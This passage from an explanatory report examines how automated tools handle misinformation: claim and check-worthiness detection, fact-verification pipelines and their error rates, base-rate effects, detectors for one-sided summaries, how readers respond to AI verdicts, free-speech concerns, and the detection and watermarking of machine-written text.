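The labels did not record whether a study was sound or even existed. An invented claim such as "A survey of 900 diners in Ohio found that a $15 wage would close one in three" would probably score well, because it has a word for a study, "that", the topic and a bad outcome in the order the search matches.

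The claim detector in the 2020 IBM study has the same limitation. Gretz and colleagues trained it on the newspaper claims they had used for their news model, plus fragments from the same newspapers that people had labeled as non-claims. The two groups differ in whether they state a claim, and nobody sorted them by accuracy, so the detector could learn to tell true claims from false ones only by accident.

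Detectors may not even learn what a claim is in general. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, trained BERT and three similar models on 17 collections of labeled sentences. They scored the models with F1, which combines *precision* (the share of flagged sentences that belong in the category) and *recall* (the share of sentences in the category that the model flags) and has a maximum of 1. The best models averaged 0.79 when trained and tested on the same collection. When the researchers tested models on a different collection, 97 percent of the scores were below that average and 62 percent were below 0.65.

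The researchers then deleted punctuation and words such as "because" and "should", which help to mark a sentence as an argument. "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". For three of the four models, the deletions barely changed the average score across collections. Those models had apparently learned more about which subjects come up in arguments than about how people argue. Part of the drop between collections occurred because the people who made them defined arguments and claims differently. Training on many collections at once helped. Still, an operator who applies a detector trained on newspapers to social media posts about a new issue should expect it to do worse than its published score.

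### Which claims deserve a fact-checker's time

Fact-checkers need about a day to research and write up one claim, so they have to choose. ClaimBuster, from the University of Texas at Arlington and partners, ranks sentences to help them do so. Hassan, Arslan and colleagues, in *Toward Automated Fact-Checking*, described the system in 2017, and Arslan, Hassan and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims*, later released the full training data. It contains 23,533 sentences spoken by candidates in American presidential debates from 1960 to 2016. Trained coders sorted them into three groups:

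- About 66 percent were not factual, such as "I think the Head Start program is a great program."
- About 10 percent were factual but unimportant, such as "I was Governor of Georgia for four years."
- About 24 percent were check-worthy, such as a statement that the country had lost 163,000 jobs in the last month.

ClaimBuster's score is the estimated probability that a sentence belongs in the check-worthy group. In the 2017 version, the most useful clues were past-tense verbs and numbers. Numbers appeared in 45 percent of the check-worthy sentences and 6 percent of the non-factual ones. These clues help identify factual statements, whether or not the numbers in them are correct.

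When ClaimBuster labeled a sentence check-worthy, it was right 72 percent of the time, and it found 67 percent of the check-worthy sentences. Its scores also partly matched journalists' choices. In the 2016 primary debates, sentences that CNN chose to check averaged 0.433, compared with 0.258 for the rest. With an average that low, a journalist who read only sentences scoring above 0.5 would have missed many of CNN's picks. On Twitter, where the language differs from that of debates, only five of the ten top-ranked posts in a sample of 1,000 were check-worthy.

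Hassan and colleagues also tested whether an existing classifier that separates subjective from objective sentences could remove non-factual ones. It was almost useless for this nearly identical-sounding task, labeling 574 of 731 non-factual sentences objective.

Recent definitions of check-worthiness still have two parts. According to *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), a text must contain a verifiable assertion, and the assertion must be of interest to the public or able to affect it. The second part is a matter of judgment. *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that it varies with the topic and the audience, and can change as a story develops.

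Researchers compare such systems in CheckThat!, a yearly competition. *Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab on Automatic Identification and Verification* (2018) reports that the best English system scored 0.18 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect. The organizers later switched to F1. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Check-Worthiness Estimation* (Hasanain, Suwaileh and colleagues, 2024) reports best F1 scores of 0.802 in English, 0.732 in Dutch and 0.569 in Arabic. A simple baseline scored 0.307 in English. The 2026 competition has no check-worthiness task and focuses on later stages of fact-checking.

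Much larger models have not solved the problem. *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (Amatya, V and Setty, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, giving each a list of criteria and six examples. Their F1 scores for the check-worthy group were 0.73 and 0.76 on English sentences from the 2024 competition data, and 0.69 and 0.63 on the 2016 presidential debates. The competition sentences were not the ones used for the official 2024 ranking, so these results do not show that the new models are worse than that year's winner, a fine-tuned version of the small model Llama 2.

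Many of the errors seem to come from models applying a different standard from the human coders'. Amatya and colleagues corrected each score using similar sentences that people had already labeled. If a model had scored the ten most similar sentences 0.2 too high on average, for example, the program subtracted 0.2 from the new score. This raised Claude's F1 to about 0.84 on the competition data and 0.72 on the debates. The model had not changed, so it must have understood many of the sentences well enough but used the wrong cutoff.

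The models had instructions to give the highest scores to claims about society that rest on numbers or studies. The Ohio survey would therefore go to the top of a fact-checker's list, and rightly so, as would an accurate report of the Congressional Budget Office's estimate. A high score is a reason to check a claim, and an operator who treated it as a sign that the claim is false would remove much of the best evidence in a debate.

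### The filter in the IBM study

Gretz and colleagues compared three existing programs to find one that could pick the best of their generated texts. One was the claim detector, and another scored how clearly a text took a side. The third was trained on people's ratings to score argument quality, which mostly reflected grammar, clarity and spelling.

The test used 331 texts from the trials on 35 topics. People had judged 211 of them good, meaning that they were plausible and took a side, and the other 120 bad. The researchers measured how well each program's scores matched these labels, then ranked the texts within each topic and counted the good ones at the top and bottom.

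| Program | Correlation with the labels | Good texts among the top three per topic | Good texts among the bottom three per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim detector | 0.41 | 81 | 40 |
| Stance | 0.12 | 70 | 56 |
| Argument quality | 0.01 | 71 | 67 |

The claim detector was clearly the best of the three, but it was far from reliable. When each group included three texts from every topic, 77 percent of the texts the detector ranked highest were good, compared with 64 percent of all the texts. But 38 percent of the texts it ranked lowest were also good.

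One of the bad texts suggests why the other two programs failed. On a proposal to ban lotteries, a model wrote that "lotteries are a great way for children to learn about different cultures". The sentence is grammatical and plainly favors lotteries, but hardly anyone would say it. The stance program also gave almost every generated text close to the maximum score, so its scores were of little use for ranking them.

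In the final test, the detector kept seven of the 20 texts on each topic. The share of good texts was 79.5 percent for the news model, up from 73 percent in the unfiltered trials, and 57 percent for the argument model, up from 51. The final test used different topics from the unfiltered trials, so these gains are only a rough guide to how much the filter helped.

The filter keeps texts that read like something a person would say for or against a proposal. Many false claims do, including the one about flu vaccination, which the debater who audited the generated claims marked as common. That claim almost certainly passed the filter, because flu vaccination was one of the final test topics and people rated only texts that the detector had kept. A popular falsehood may be more likely to pass than an obscure truth, because it resembles claims that newspapers have already printed.

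Such a filter is useful to someone who wants to mislead the public, because it removes the absurd sentences that would expose the operation and keeps the believable ones. Gretz and colleagues mention that a user could set a strict threshold and keep generating texts until enough of them pass. Each text costs almost nothing to generate, so a propagandist could discard most of them.

A website could not protect its readers by reversing the filter either, because removing high-scoring texts would delete honest and dishonest claims from every side and leave the nonsense.

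Gretz and colleagues used the detector to improve quality, so none of this is a fault in their study. They write that its purpose was to "weed out poorly-generated claims", and they describe separating true from false statements in generated text as a new problem for fact verification. It is a misreading to cite their result as evidence that claim detectors stop misinformation.

### Four statements and five tools

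The table gives the answer each tool should return if it worked perfectly. The flu claim, shortened here, and the sentence about the workweek came from the IBM models. The gambling example comes from the study's instructions to its raters.

| Statement | Claim about the topic? | Stance | Worth checking? | True? | Did a model write it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Flu vaccinations are associated with higher rates of serious health complications." | Yes | Against mandatory vaccination | Yes | No | Yes |
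| "Official economists estimated that a $15 minimum wage would cost 1.3 million jobs." | Yes | Against the $15 minimum | Yes | Yes | Depends on the writer |
| "Gambling is an important basic right." | Yes | Against a ban | No | No verdict | Depends on the writer |
| "The workweek is the best time to start a family." | No | Neither | No | No verdict | Yes |

The claim detector rejects only the sentence about the workweek, which is the least likely of the four to mislead anyone. The stance detector puts the false claim, the selective claim and the opinion in the same category because all three oppose a proposal, so a website that filtered by stance would block one side of the debate.

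Check-worthiness scoring correctly sends the flu claim and the job-loss claim to the same fact-checker, who still has to check whether they are true. Machine-text detection groups the flu claim with the nonsense. If a campaigner had written the same flu claim by hand, the correct answer in the last column would change to "no", even though the claim would be just as false.

Only fact verification separates the flu claim from the job-loss claim, and it approves a statement that leaves out 17 million raises.

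Fact-checking systems often combine several of these tools. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence in which a program first decides whether a claim is worth checking, then looks for earlier fact-checks of similar claims, gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. Each step can lose claims that a later step would have caught. If the first step performed as ClaimBuster did in 2017, a third of the check-worthy claims would never reach the verifier. The selective claim about jobs would probably pass every step and be marked as true.

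## Filters that check for truth or balance

A filter that verifies facts works in several steps, and a mistake at any step can make its verdict wrong.

### From a post to a verdict

Suppose someone posts: "Nobody who works full time should be poor, but a $15 wage would backfire. A survey of 900 diners in Ohio found that it would close one in three, and official economists estimated that it would cost 1.3 million jobs." An automatic filter would typically process the post like this:

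1. It extracts the claims by splitting the post into separate statements and rewriting each one so that it makes sense alone. For example, it replaces "it" with "a $15 minimum wage".
2. It chooses which claims to check. Here it drops the sentence about poverty, which is an opinion, and keeps the survey and the job estimate.
3. It searches the web or a stored collection of documents and keeps a few relevant passages.
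4. A language model reads the claim and the passages and gives a verdict, usually "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence".
5. The filter blocks the post, labels it or ranks it lower in people's feeds, depending on the verdict.

The filter would rate the job estimate as supported. It would find no evidence about the invented survey, so the right verdict is "not enough evidence", as it would be for a real survey that nobody put online. A filter that blocks only refuted claims would therefore let the invented survey through, while one that blocks every unproven claim would remove a lot of honest material.

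A filter can make mistakes as early as the step where it picks out claims to check. In examples from *AFaCTA*, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, overlooked checkable facts in opinionated posts. For instance, it treated a sarcastic post about the media's advice during the pandemic as the writer's interpretation, although the researchers thought one could check whether any outlet had given that advice.

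Fact-checking systems can also make mistakes after finding the right evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traced 293 claims through a system that used a small open model. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The system retrieved a sentence saying that the holiday honors them, and the model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A safety rule changed the verdict to "not enough information" because it found no supporting passage. Another rule, meant for claims about what someone said, applied an extra review to "35% of revenue goes to states" because the program read "states" as a verb. The review threw out a correct verdict.

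Each step of the filter misses some false claims, and these losses compound. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 false claims, extraction finds 90 percent of them, and selection passes on 80 percent of those. If the remaining steps produce the right verdict 77 percent of the time, the filter catches about 554 of the 1,000. The extraction and selection figures are illustrative, but 77 percent is about the best recent result on one standard test.

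### Accuracy on real-world claims

That test uses AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that fact-checking organizations have investigated. In contests based on it, a system gets credit for a verdict only if it also retrieves adequate evidence. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) reports a best score of 63 percent in the first contest. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) report a best score of 33.2 percent a year later in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*.

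The 2025 contest allowed only open models that could run on one graphics card and check a claim in about a minute. The organizers also replaced their measure of evidence, because the 2024 measure had almost no correlation with human ratings. The drop in scores therefore does not mean that the systems got worse. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor for claims that combine text and images. The best system scored 54.6 percent, with a lower threshold for evidence.

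Language models score higher at fact-checking when only the verdict counts. Chen, He and Li (2026), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, gave models written guidance based on the fact-checking manuals of the news agency Agence France-Presse. Their best version gave the right verdict on 76.9 percent of 491 AVeriTeC claims, up from 73.9 percent without the guidance. But a program that always answered "refuted" would score about 61 percent, because that share of the claims is false.

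Finding the evidence is a large part of the difficulty. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), models were 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate when given evidence that people had selected. In Pavlíček and colleagues' test, accuracy on AVeriTeC claims fell from 65 percent when the system searched a few hand-picked answers per claim to 36 percent when it searched an average of about 730 archived web documents. This comparison overstates how much searching lowers accuracy, because for most claims the archive lacked at least one page that the human checkers had cited.

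A system that works well on one subject may also fail on another. The best system in Usmanova and colleagues' test of biomedical claims had an F1 score of 0.70 there but only 0.31 on social media posts about climate. On the climate posts, programs given only the claim's wording did better than systems that looked up evidence, partly because those systems retrieved poor evidence.

Most of these tests used small or older models. The strongest current models would probably do better, but they still could not retrieve evidence that is not online.

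### Agreement with human fact-checkers

Human fact-checkers often disagree with one another, which limits how well any program can match them. On the social network X, people often ask the company's chatbot, Grok, whether a post is true. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a study by Renault and colleagues of 188 such posts. Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.3 percent among the professionals themselves. By this measure Grok was almost as good as a human fact-checker, but agreement this low also makes any single verdict uncertain, whether it comes from Grok or a professional.

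The experts who judged factual claims for *NewsBench* had an agreement score of 0.39, where 1 is perfect, and they differed mostly over how strictly to apply the standard. A fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60 percent of these cases, the AI was right or the claim was ambiguous. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained.

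Agreement is higher on encyclopedic claims. In *LLMpedia* (2026), people agreed with a model's "supported" and "insufficient" verdicts 88 to 94 percent of the time. They agreed least with its "refuted" verdicts, because they and the model often differed over whether the evidence contradicted a claim or just didn't mention it.

Automatic checkers can also differ in what they flag. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) compares two of them on 2,000 claims written by Reddit's AI search tool. One flagged 28.8 percent of the claims as unsupported and the other flagged 11.0 percent, so switching checkers could more than double the number of flagged claims.

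### Why most flags can be wrong

When falsehoods are rare, even an accurate filter can flag more true posts than false ones. Suppose 5 percent of 10,000 posts are false, and a filter correctly classifies 90 percent of both the true and the false posts. It catches 450 of the 500 false posts but also flags 950 of the 9,500 true ones, so only about a third of its 1,400 flags are correct.

In general, the share of flags that are correct is

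bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

where b is the base rate, s is the share of false posts that the filter catches, and f is the share of true posts that it wrongly flags. When b is small, the true posts so outnumber the false ones that even a low f produces many wrong flags.

The base rate depends on which posts the filter checks. Wack and Warren studied 19,042 posts that X users had asked Grok about and that Grok judged true or false. It judged 51.4 percent of them true and the rest false. The table shows how the same filter would do on posts like these.

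| Filter | False posts among 10,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 500 | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| Right 90% of the time | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's error rates | 500 | 462 | 4,541 | 9% |

The last row uses error rates from a real classifier. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5.4 mini on claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged 92.3 percent of the false claims but also 47.8 percent of the true ones. It would probably flag a smaller share of ordinary true posts, since PolitiFact tends to check claims that sound doubtful. Still, a high detection rate alone gives little indication of how many flags are correct.

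When only about a third of flagged posts are false, the filter's usefulness depends on how the flags are used. If the filter blocks flagged posts automatically, it removes about two true posts for every false one. If it sends them to people for review, the reviewers read 1,400 posts instead of 10,000 and still see 90 percent of the false ones.

### Opinions, disputed evidence and new claims

A filter that checks for truth can't check an opinion. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test based on misinformation written by language models, rates how checkable each article is. Pure opinion and vague rhetoric get the lowest rating because they contain no specific false claim. A propagandist who knows this can write "everyone has seen what a $15 wage does to small towns" instead of citing a survey that could be checked.

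Evidence on contested topics is often mixed or missing. Fact-checking systems are supposed to report when it is, but no system in the 2025 AVeriTeC contest scored above 0.1 out of 1 on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence. Such claims made up only about 6 percent of the test, so a team could ignore them and still do well.

Some models give a verdict without good evidence, while others often decline to give one. Pavlíček and colleagues' tests included 34 claims with too little evidence for a verdict, taken from a Wikipedia-based collection. The system correctly withheld judgment on 24 of them when it searched a small set of passages, but on only six when it searched all of Wikipedia and found related pages. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43 percent of 61,514 claims. It was right on 73 percent of the rest, or about 42 percent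 of all the claims.

New claims are harder to check than familiar ones because no earlier fact-check exists. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 15 models could reproduce PolitiFact's ratings on its six-step scale. Standard models working from memory had F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3, and web search helped only moderately. When the models could search summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.90. Each summary stated PolitiFact's rating, so the models mainly had to find the matching article. This would work well against recycled falsehoods, but a language model can write new ones much faster than people can check them.

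Breaking news has the same problem. *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* (Chopra, 2025) reports that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers when users asked about claims from the conflict. The fighting led to a surge in AI-generated footage and recycled images, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025).

In 2023, Canyu Chen and Kai Shu found that both people and automatic detectors could find misinformation written by a language model harder to recognize than human-written misinformation with the same meaning. The detectors they tested judged the text without looking up evidence, so a change of style could affect the result. A filter that compares claims with evidence should depend less on style. *VEX-Bench* reflects a shift in research toward checking evidence, as it examines how much work it would take to verify what a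 model wrote.

### True but misleading content

A selective claim can pass every step because it is true. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand showed how much this can matter in a 2024 study of COVID-19 vaccine content on Facebook. They combined survey experiments with data on what Americans saw there in early 2021 to estimate how 13,206 links had affected people's intention to get vaccinated.

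Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation lowered people's intention to get vaccinated more per view, but few people saw them. Unflagged links that encouraged doubts about vaccines reached far more people, and Allen and colleagues estimated that their total effect was 46 times as large. The most viewed was an accurate *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after getting a vaccine. It had nearly 55 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. Its headline said that health officials were investigating the cause, but not how rare such deaths were.

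These are estimates of intentions, and nobody observed whether the people who saw the links got vaccinated. But the gap is so large that even a perfect filter for false claims would probably have prevented only a small part of the harm. Deleting the *Tribune* story would also have been wrong, because a newspaper should report an unexplained death. The remedy would have been to add the missing context.

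The AVeriTeC fact-checking dataset labels some claims "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". One example is a politician's claim that the United States had reduced its greenhouse gas emissions in previous years. Emissions did fall between 2007 and 2017, but they rose in 2018. A system has to find both facts to recognize that the claim is cherry-picked, and the low scores in this category show that systems seldom do.

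### A filter for one-sidedness

A program can look for omissions if it has a list of what a fair text should include. In the Google study *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024), Chang, Tomanek and colleagues tested this on 72 disputed questions, such as whether abortion should be legal. They took arguments for and against from ProCon, a website run by the publisher Britannica, and had a language model summarize one to three arguments from each side. A detector then checked whether the summary left out any of these arguments or added others.

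The researchers compared three detectors. One counted the words that the summary and the list had in common, and another measured how strongly each word of the list had influenced the summary. The third was a language model that they trained as a classifier. They created errors to train it on by editing the lists and leaving the summaries unchanged. If they added an argument to a list, the summary omitted it. If they deleted one, the summary contained an argument that counted as invented because it was no longer on the list.

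Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen faulty summary as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing would score 50 percent.

| Detector | Invented arguments | Omitted arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 84.0% | 79.5% |
| Influence of each word | 80.8% | 85.2% |
| Trained language model | 95.3% | 90.5% |

These results are for whole arguments. A skilled propagandist would prefer subtler changes, such as leaving out part of an argument or turning "consensus" into "unanimity". On these, the trained model's scores fell to 85.1 percent for inventions and 75.6 percent for omissions.

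The method also depends entirely on the list of arguments. If the list for the $15 minimum wage included the lost jobs but not the 17 million raises, the detector would pass a summary that left out the raises and fail one that mentioned them, because it treats anything missing from the list as invented, even if it is true. It would also pass false arguments that were on the list. The researchers always supplied equal numbers of arguments for each side, which could create false balance on a question where the evidence is lopsided.

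A filter that checks text against a list of arguments suits long summaries and chatbot answers better than social media posts. Nearly every short post omits most of the arguments on any list, so a strict filter would flag nearly all of them, including those by honest advocates. A more useful tool for posts might show readers the most important omitted argument and let them judge.

### How readers respond to automatic verdicts

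A correct verdict helps only if people use it well. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 2,159 Americans and 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw a ChatGPT verdict below each headline, others saw human fact-checks, and a control group saw only the headlines.

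ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines. It recognized only 3 of the 20 true ones, called 4 false and was unsure about the other 13. The researchers measured *discernment*, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's verdicts lowered it by 4.5 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

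When ChatGPT called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by about 13 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by about 9 points, perhaps because people took the lack of a firm rejection as a sign that the headline might be true. The human fact-checks helped mostly by increasing belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT seldom confirmed.

Better models seem to help more. *@Grok Is This True?*, an earlier version of the study by Renault and colleagues, describes an experiment with 1,592 Americans in which AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. However, when participants knew which AI had written a verdict, Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to Grok's verdicts, but not to those from Perplexity, an AI search company.

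A check also helps only if readers look at it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which 477 people got false health information from a chatbot, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Some saw a small warning icon, and others got a button that let them check whether evidence supported the answer. Nearly half of those who got the button clicked it, and trust fell only among those who did. They may have been more suspicious from the start, so the button may have caused only part of the drop in trust.

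Warnings on some false headlines can also make people more likely to believe the unlabeled ones, according to experiments that Wack and Warren cite. Confirming true posts might reduce this problem, but current systems seldom do so. On X, volunteers write Community Notes to add context to posts, but the rules don't allow the site to display a note confirming that a post is accurate. Volunteers had still written 2,981 such notes on the posts that Wack and Warren studied.

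### Who decides what is true

The free-speech objection to filters, in line with Mill's warning about suppressing opinions, is that they let whoever runs them decide which opinions and evidence the public may see. In February 2021, for example, Facebook began removing posts that said COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped over three months later, in May, after scientists and the US government had begun to treat a laboratory origin as a serious possibility. The origin of the virus remains unsettled.

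Automation does not make the decision neutral. DeVerna and colleagues' 2025 study found that the sources cited by models with web search leaned strongly liberal, judging by the politics of the Twitter users who shared them. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier studies found the same pattern with professional fact-checkers and crowds, so it may reflect a real difference in the accuracy of the posts. A filter would still remove more posts from one side, and many of the people affected would see that as censorship.

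One reply is that websites make such choices anyway, since every feed ranks some posts above others, and that in the United States the constitutional right to free speech restricts the government rather than private companies. This answers the legal objection better than the practical one, because a few companies control what a large share of the public sees. Removing human fact-checkers does not remove this power. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports that social media companies have moved away from human fact-checkers and built chatbots into their platforms instead. The chatbots' developers now make many of the judgments that fact-checkers used to make.

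Another approach is to let a politically mixed crowd decide. X displays a Community Note only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. An observer quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review says that people skeptical of fact-checkers tend to regard these notes as fairly reliable. But agreement across political lines is rare on the most contested posts. Only 3.3 percent of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample had a displayed note. AI programs now write notes too, and one wrote an incorrect note about a video of the "No Kings" protests against President Trump, then posted a correction.

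The objection is strongest against automatic blocking, because people cannot argue with a post they never see, and weakest against labels that link to their evidence, which readers can check and dispute. A company could block only claims that almost everyone agrees are false, such as a wrong date for an election, and label the others. It would still have to decide which claims to block, and in February 2021 Facebook would have wrongly included the laboratory theory.

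## Detecting that a machine wrote the text

If a website could recognize text from a language model, it could label that text, limit it, or look more closely at the accounts that post it, all without ruling on what is true. Detectors have improved greatly since 2023, at least on long texts, but short posts remain hard to classify. Even a perfect detector would not show whether a claim is true.

### Classifiers and word probabilities

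The most direct method is to train a classifier on texts labeled as human or machine-written. Rowan Zellers and colleagues released an early example in 2019. They trained a language model called Grover on news, so it could write fake articles, and built a classifier on top of it to recognize them. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* that the classifier could also separate text by another model, GPT-2, from human text with 90 percent accuracy, or 94 percent after further training on examples.

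Other detectors test how predictable the words are. A language model favors likely words, so its text usually contains fewer surprises than a person's. The detector runs the text through a language model and measures how surprising the words are on average, a score called *perplexity*. DetectGPT, a 2023 method, makes small edits to the text and measures how its probability changes. The edits tend to make machine text less probable, because the machine had already chosen likely wording, but they have a less consistent effect on human text.

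These tests need no labeled examples, but they can misclassify text as machine-written when a person uses plain, common phrases. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues found that detectors often flagged essays by people who had learned English as a second language as machine-written. OpenAI withdrew its detector the same year because it was too unreliable.

### Watermarks

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that a program adds as the model writes. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the program uses a secret key and the preceding word fragment to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then makes the model somewhat more likely to pick green fragments. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green fragments.

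If the two lists are equally long, about half the fragments in a human text will be green by chance, compared with perhaps 70 percent in a watermarked one. The chance that a human text of 200 fragments has at least 140 green ones is below one in ten million. For a comment of 20 fragments, the same share is 14 green ones, and about 6 percent of human comments would have at least that many by chance.

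Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, described in *Nature* in 2024, hides the pattern differently. At each step the model uses its normal probabilities to draw several candidates for the next fragment of text. The system scores them with a function that depends on the key, then compares them in pairs, keeping the higher scorer each time, until one is left. Over a long passage, the chosen fragments have higher scores than chance would produce, which the key holder can measure. Google tried the method on about 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot, and users rated watermarked and ordinary responses about equally. The pattern is weaker where the model has little choice of words, as in a quotation or a short factual answer.

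A watermark lets the operator closely control the rate of false alarms, but it covers only models whose developers add one. Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out, so the absence of a watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. Heavy rewriting can weaken both a watermark and the stylistic clues that other detectors use.

### Accuracy on long texts

General-purpose models have recently become good detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a document and a written instruction to judge who wrote it. They used 36,427 documents from 24 collections whose documents averaged 751 words. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram, a commercial detector, each caught 97 percent of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English documents reliably known to be human-written, Gemini flagged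 one and Pangram none.

Some of the researchers work for Pangram and Google DeepMind, but an outside test supports their findings on ordinary machine text. The research group Epoch AI collected 495 passages, each about 500 words long, that 99 authors had written before 2022. It had three leading models write passages on matching topics, either from a basic prompt or in the style of one of the authors.

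| Detector (June 2026) | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, basic prompt | AI passages missed, imitated style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

The detectors missed about a quarter of the imitated scientific writing but few of the imitated short stories. Zero false alarms in 495 passages doesn't prove the false-alarm rate is zero, since a detector with a true rate of 0.6 percent would get that result about one time in 20.

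Requiring two detectors to agree can reduce false alarms. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a test on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, when any flag was almost certainly a mistake. An open version of Pangram and a word-probability detector agreed in flagging 5,278 pages, close to the roughly 5,422 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. The two therefore seem to make mistakes largely independently, and a website that acted only when both flagged a text would wrongly accuse far fewer people than one relying on either alone. It would also miss more machine-written text, but less than if the detectors' successes were unrelated too, because texts that one detector recognizes easily tend to be easy for the other.

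Many texts have both a human and a machine author. Desai and colleagues counted a person's text as machine prose if a model had edited it at all, even in a collection where the lightest edits changed only about 2 percent of the words. On texts with human ideas and machine prose, the best models were right about 80 percent of the time. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. If someone asks a chatbot to fix the grammar in a letter about the minimum wage, the letter could count as human writing by one definition and machine writing by the other.

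### Posts and comments

Claims on social media are much shorter than 500 words. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) included tests on restaurant reviews and on product reviews, which averaged about 80 words. Three commercial detectors wrongly flagged 0.5 to 2.4 percent of the human reviews and missed at most 7 percent of the machine-written ones. An older open-source detector flagged 31 percent of the human product reviews and 52 percent of the human restaurant reviews. On texts under 50 words, only Pangram largely maintained its performance. The claims the IBM system generated were all about that short.

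Those rates are probably optimistic, because Jabarian and Imas picked the best threshold for each detector and type of text using the same texts they tested the detectors on. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A website that receives every kind of writing would have to choose its thresholds without knowing which texts a machine wrote.

Detectors also do worse when they have no examples from the model that wrote the text. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) created 505,159 posts on 11 controversial topics for *When Detection Fails*. Detectors could recognize the posts when the researchers assumed the usual access to the models that wrote them, but detection fell sharply under the more realistic assumption that a campaign would keep its fine-tuned model private.

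Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, found a similar drop in detector accuracy from laboratory posts to real ones. They had models imitate real Telegram and Reddit users in 17 languages, then trained detectors on the results. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

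The best detector scored 0.97 on new posts of the same kind. None of the new detectors scored above 0.72 on posts by real AI-powered Twitter accounts, collected in 2023, and existing detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.62 on them. The best detector scored 0.98 on English posts in the researchers' own data but only 0.73 on Chinese ones.

### The theoretical limit

Even the best possible detector would not remove all of this difficulty. If models produced every text exactly as often as people do, no detector could do better than guess. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) worked out how the limit on detection depends on the difference between human and model text.

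*Total variation distance*, or TV, measures how much machine-written text differs from human-written text. For any set of texts, such as all those that mention a survey, a machine's text and a human's text each have some probability of falling in the set. TV is the largest difference between those two probabilities across all possible sets. It is 0 if machines and people produce each text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

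The texts that a detector flags are also a set. The share of machine texts it catches can therefore exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. From this it follows that, for any detector,

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

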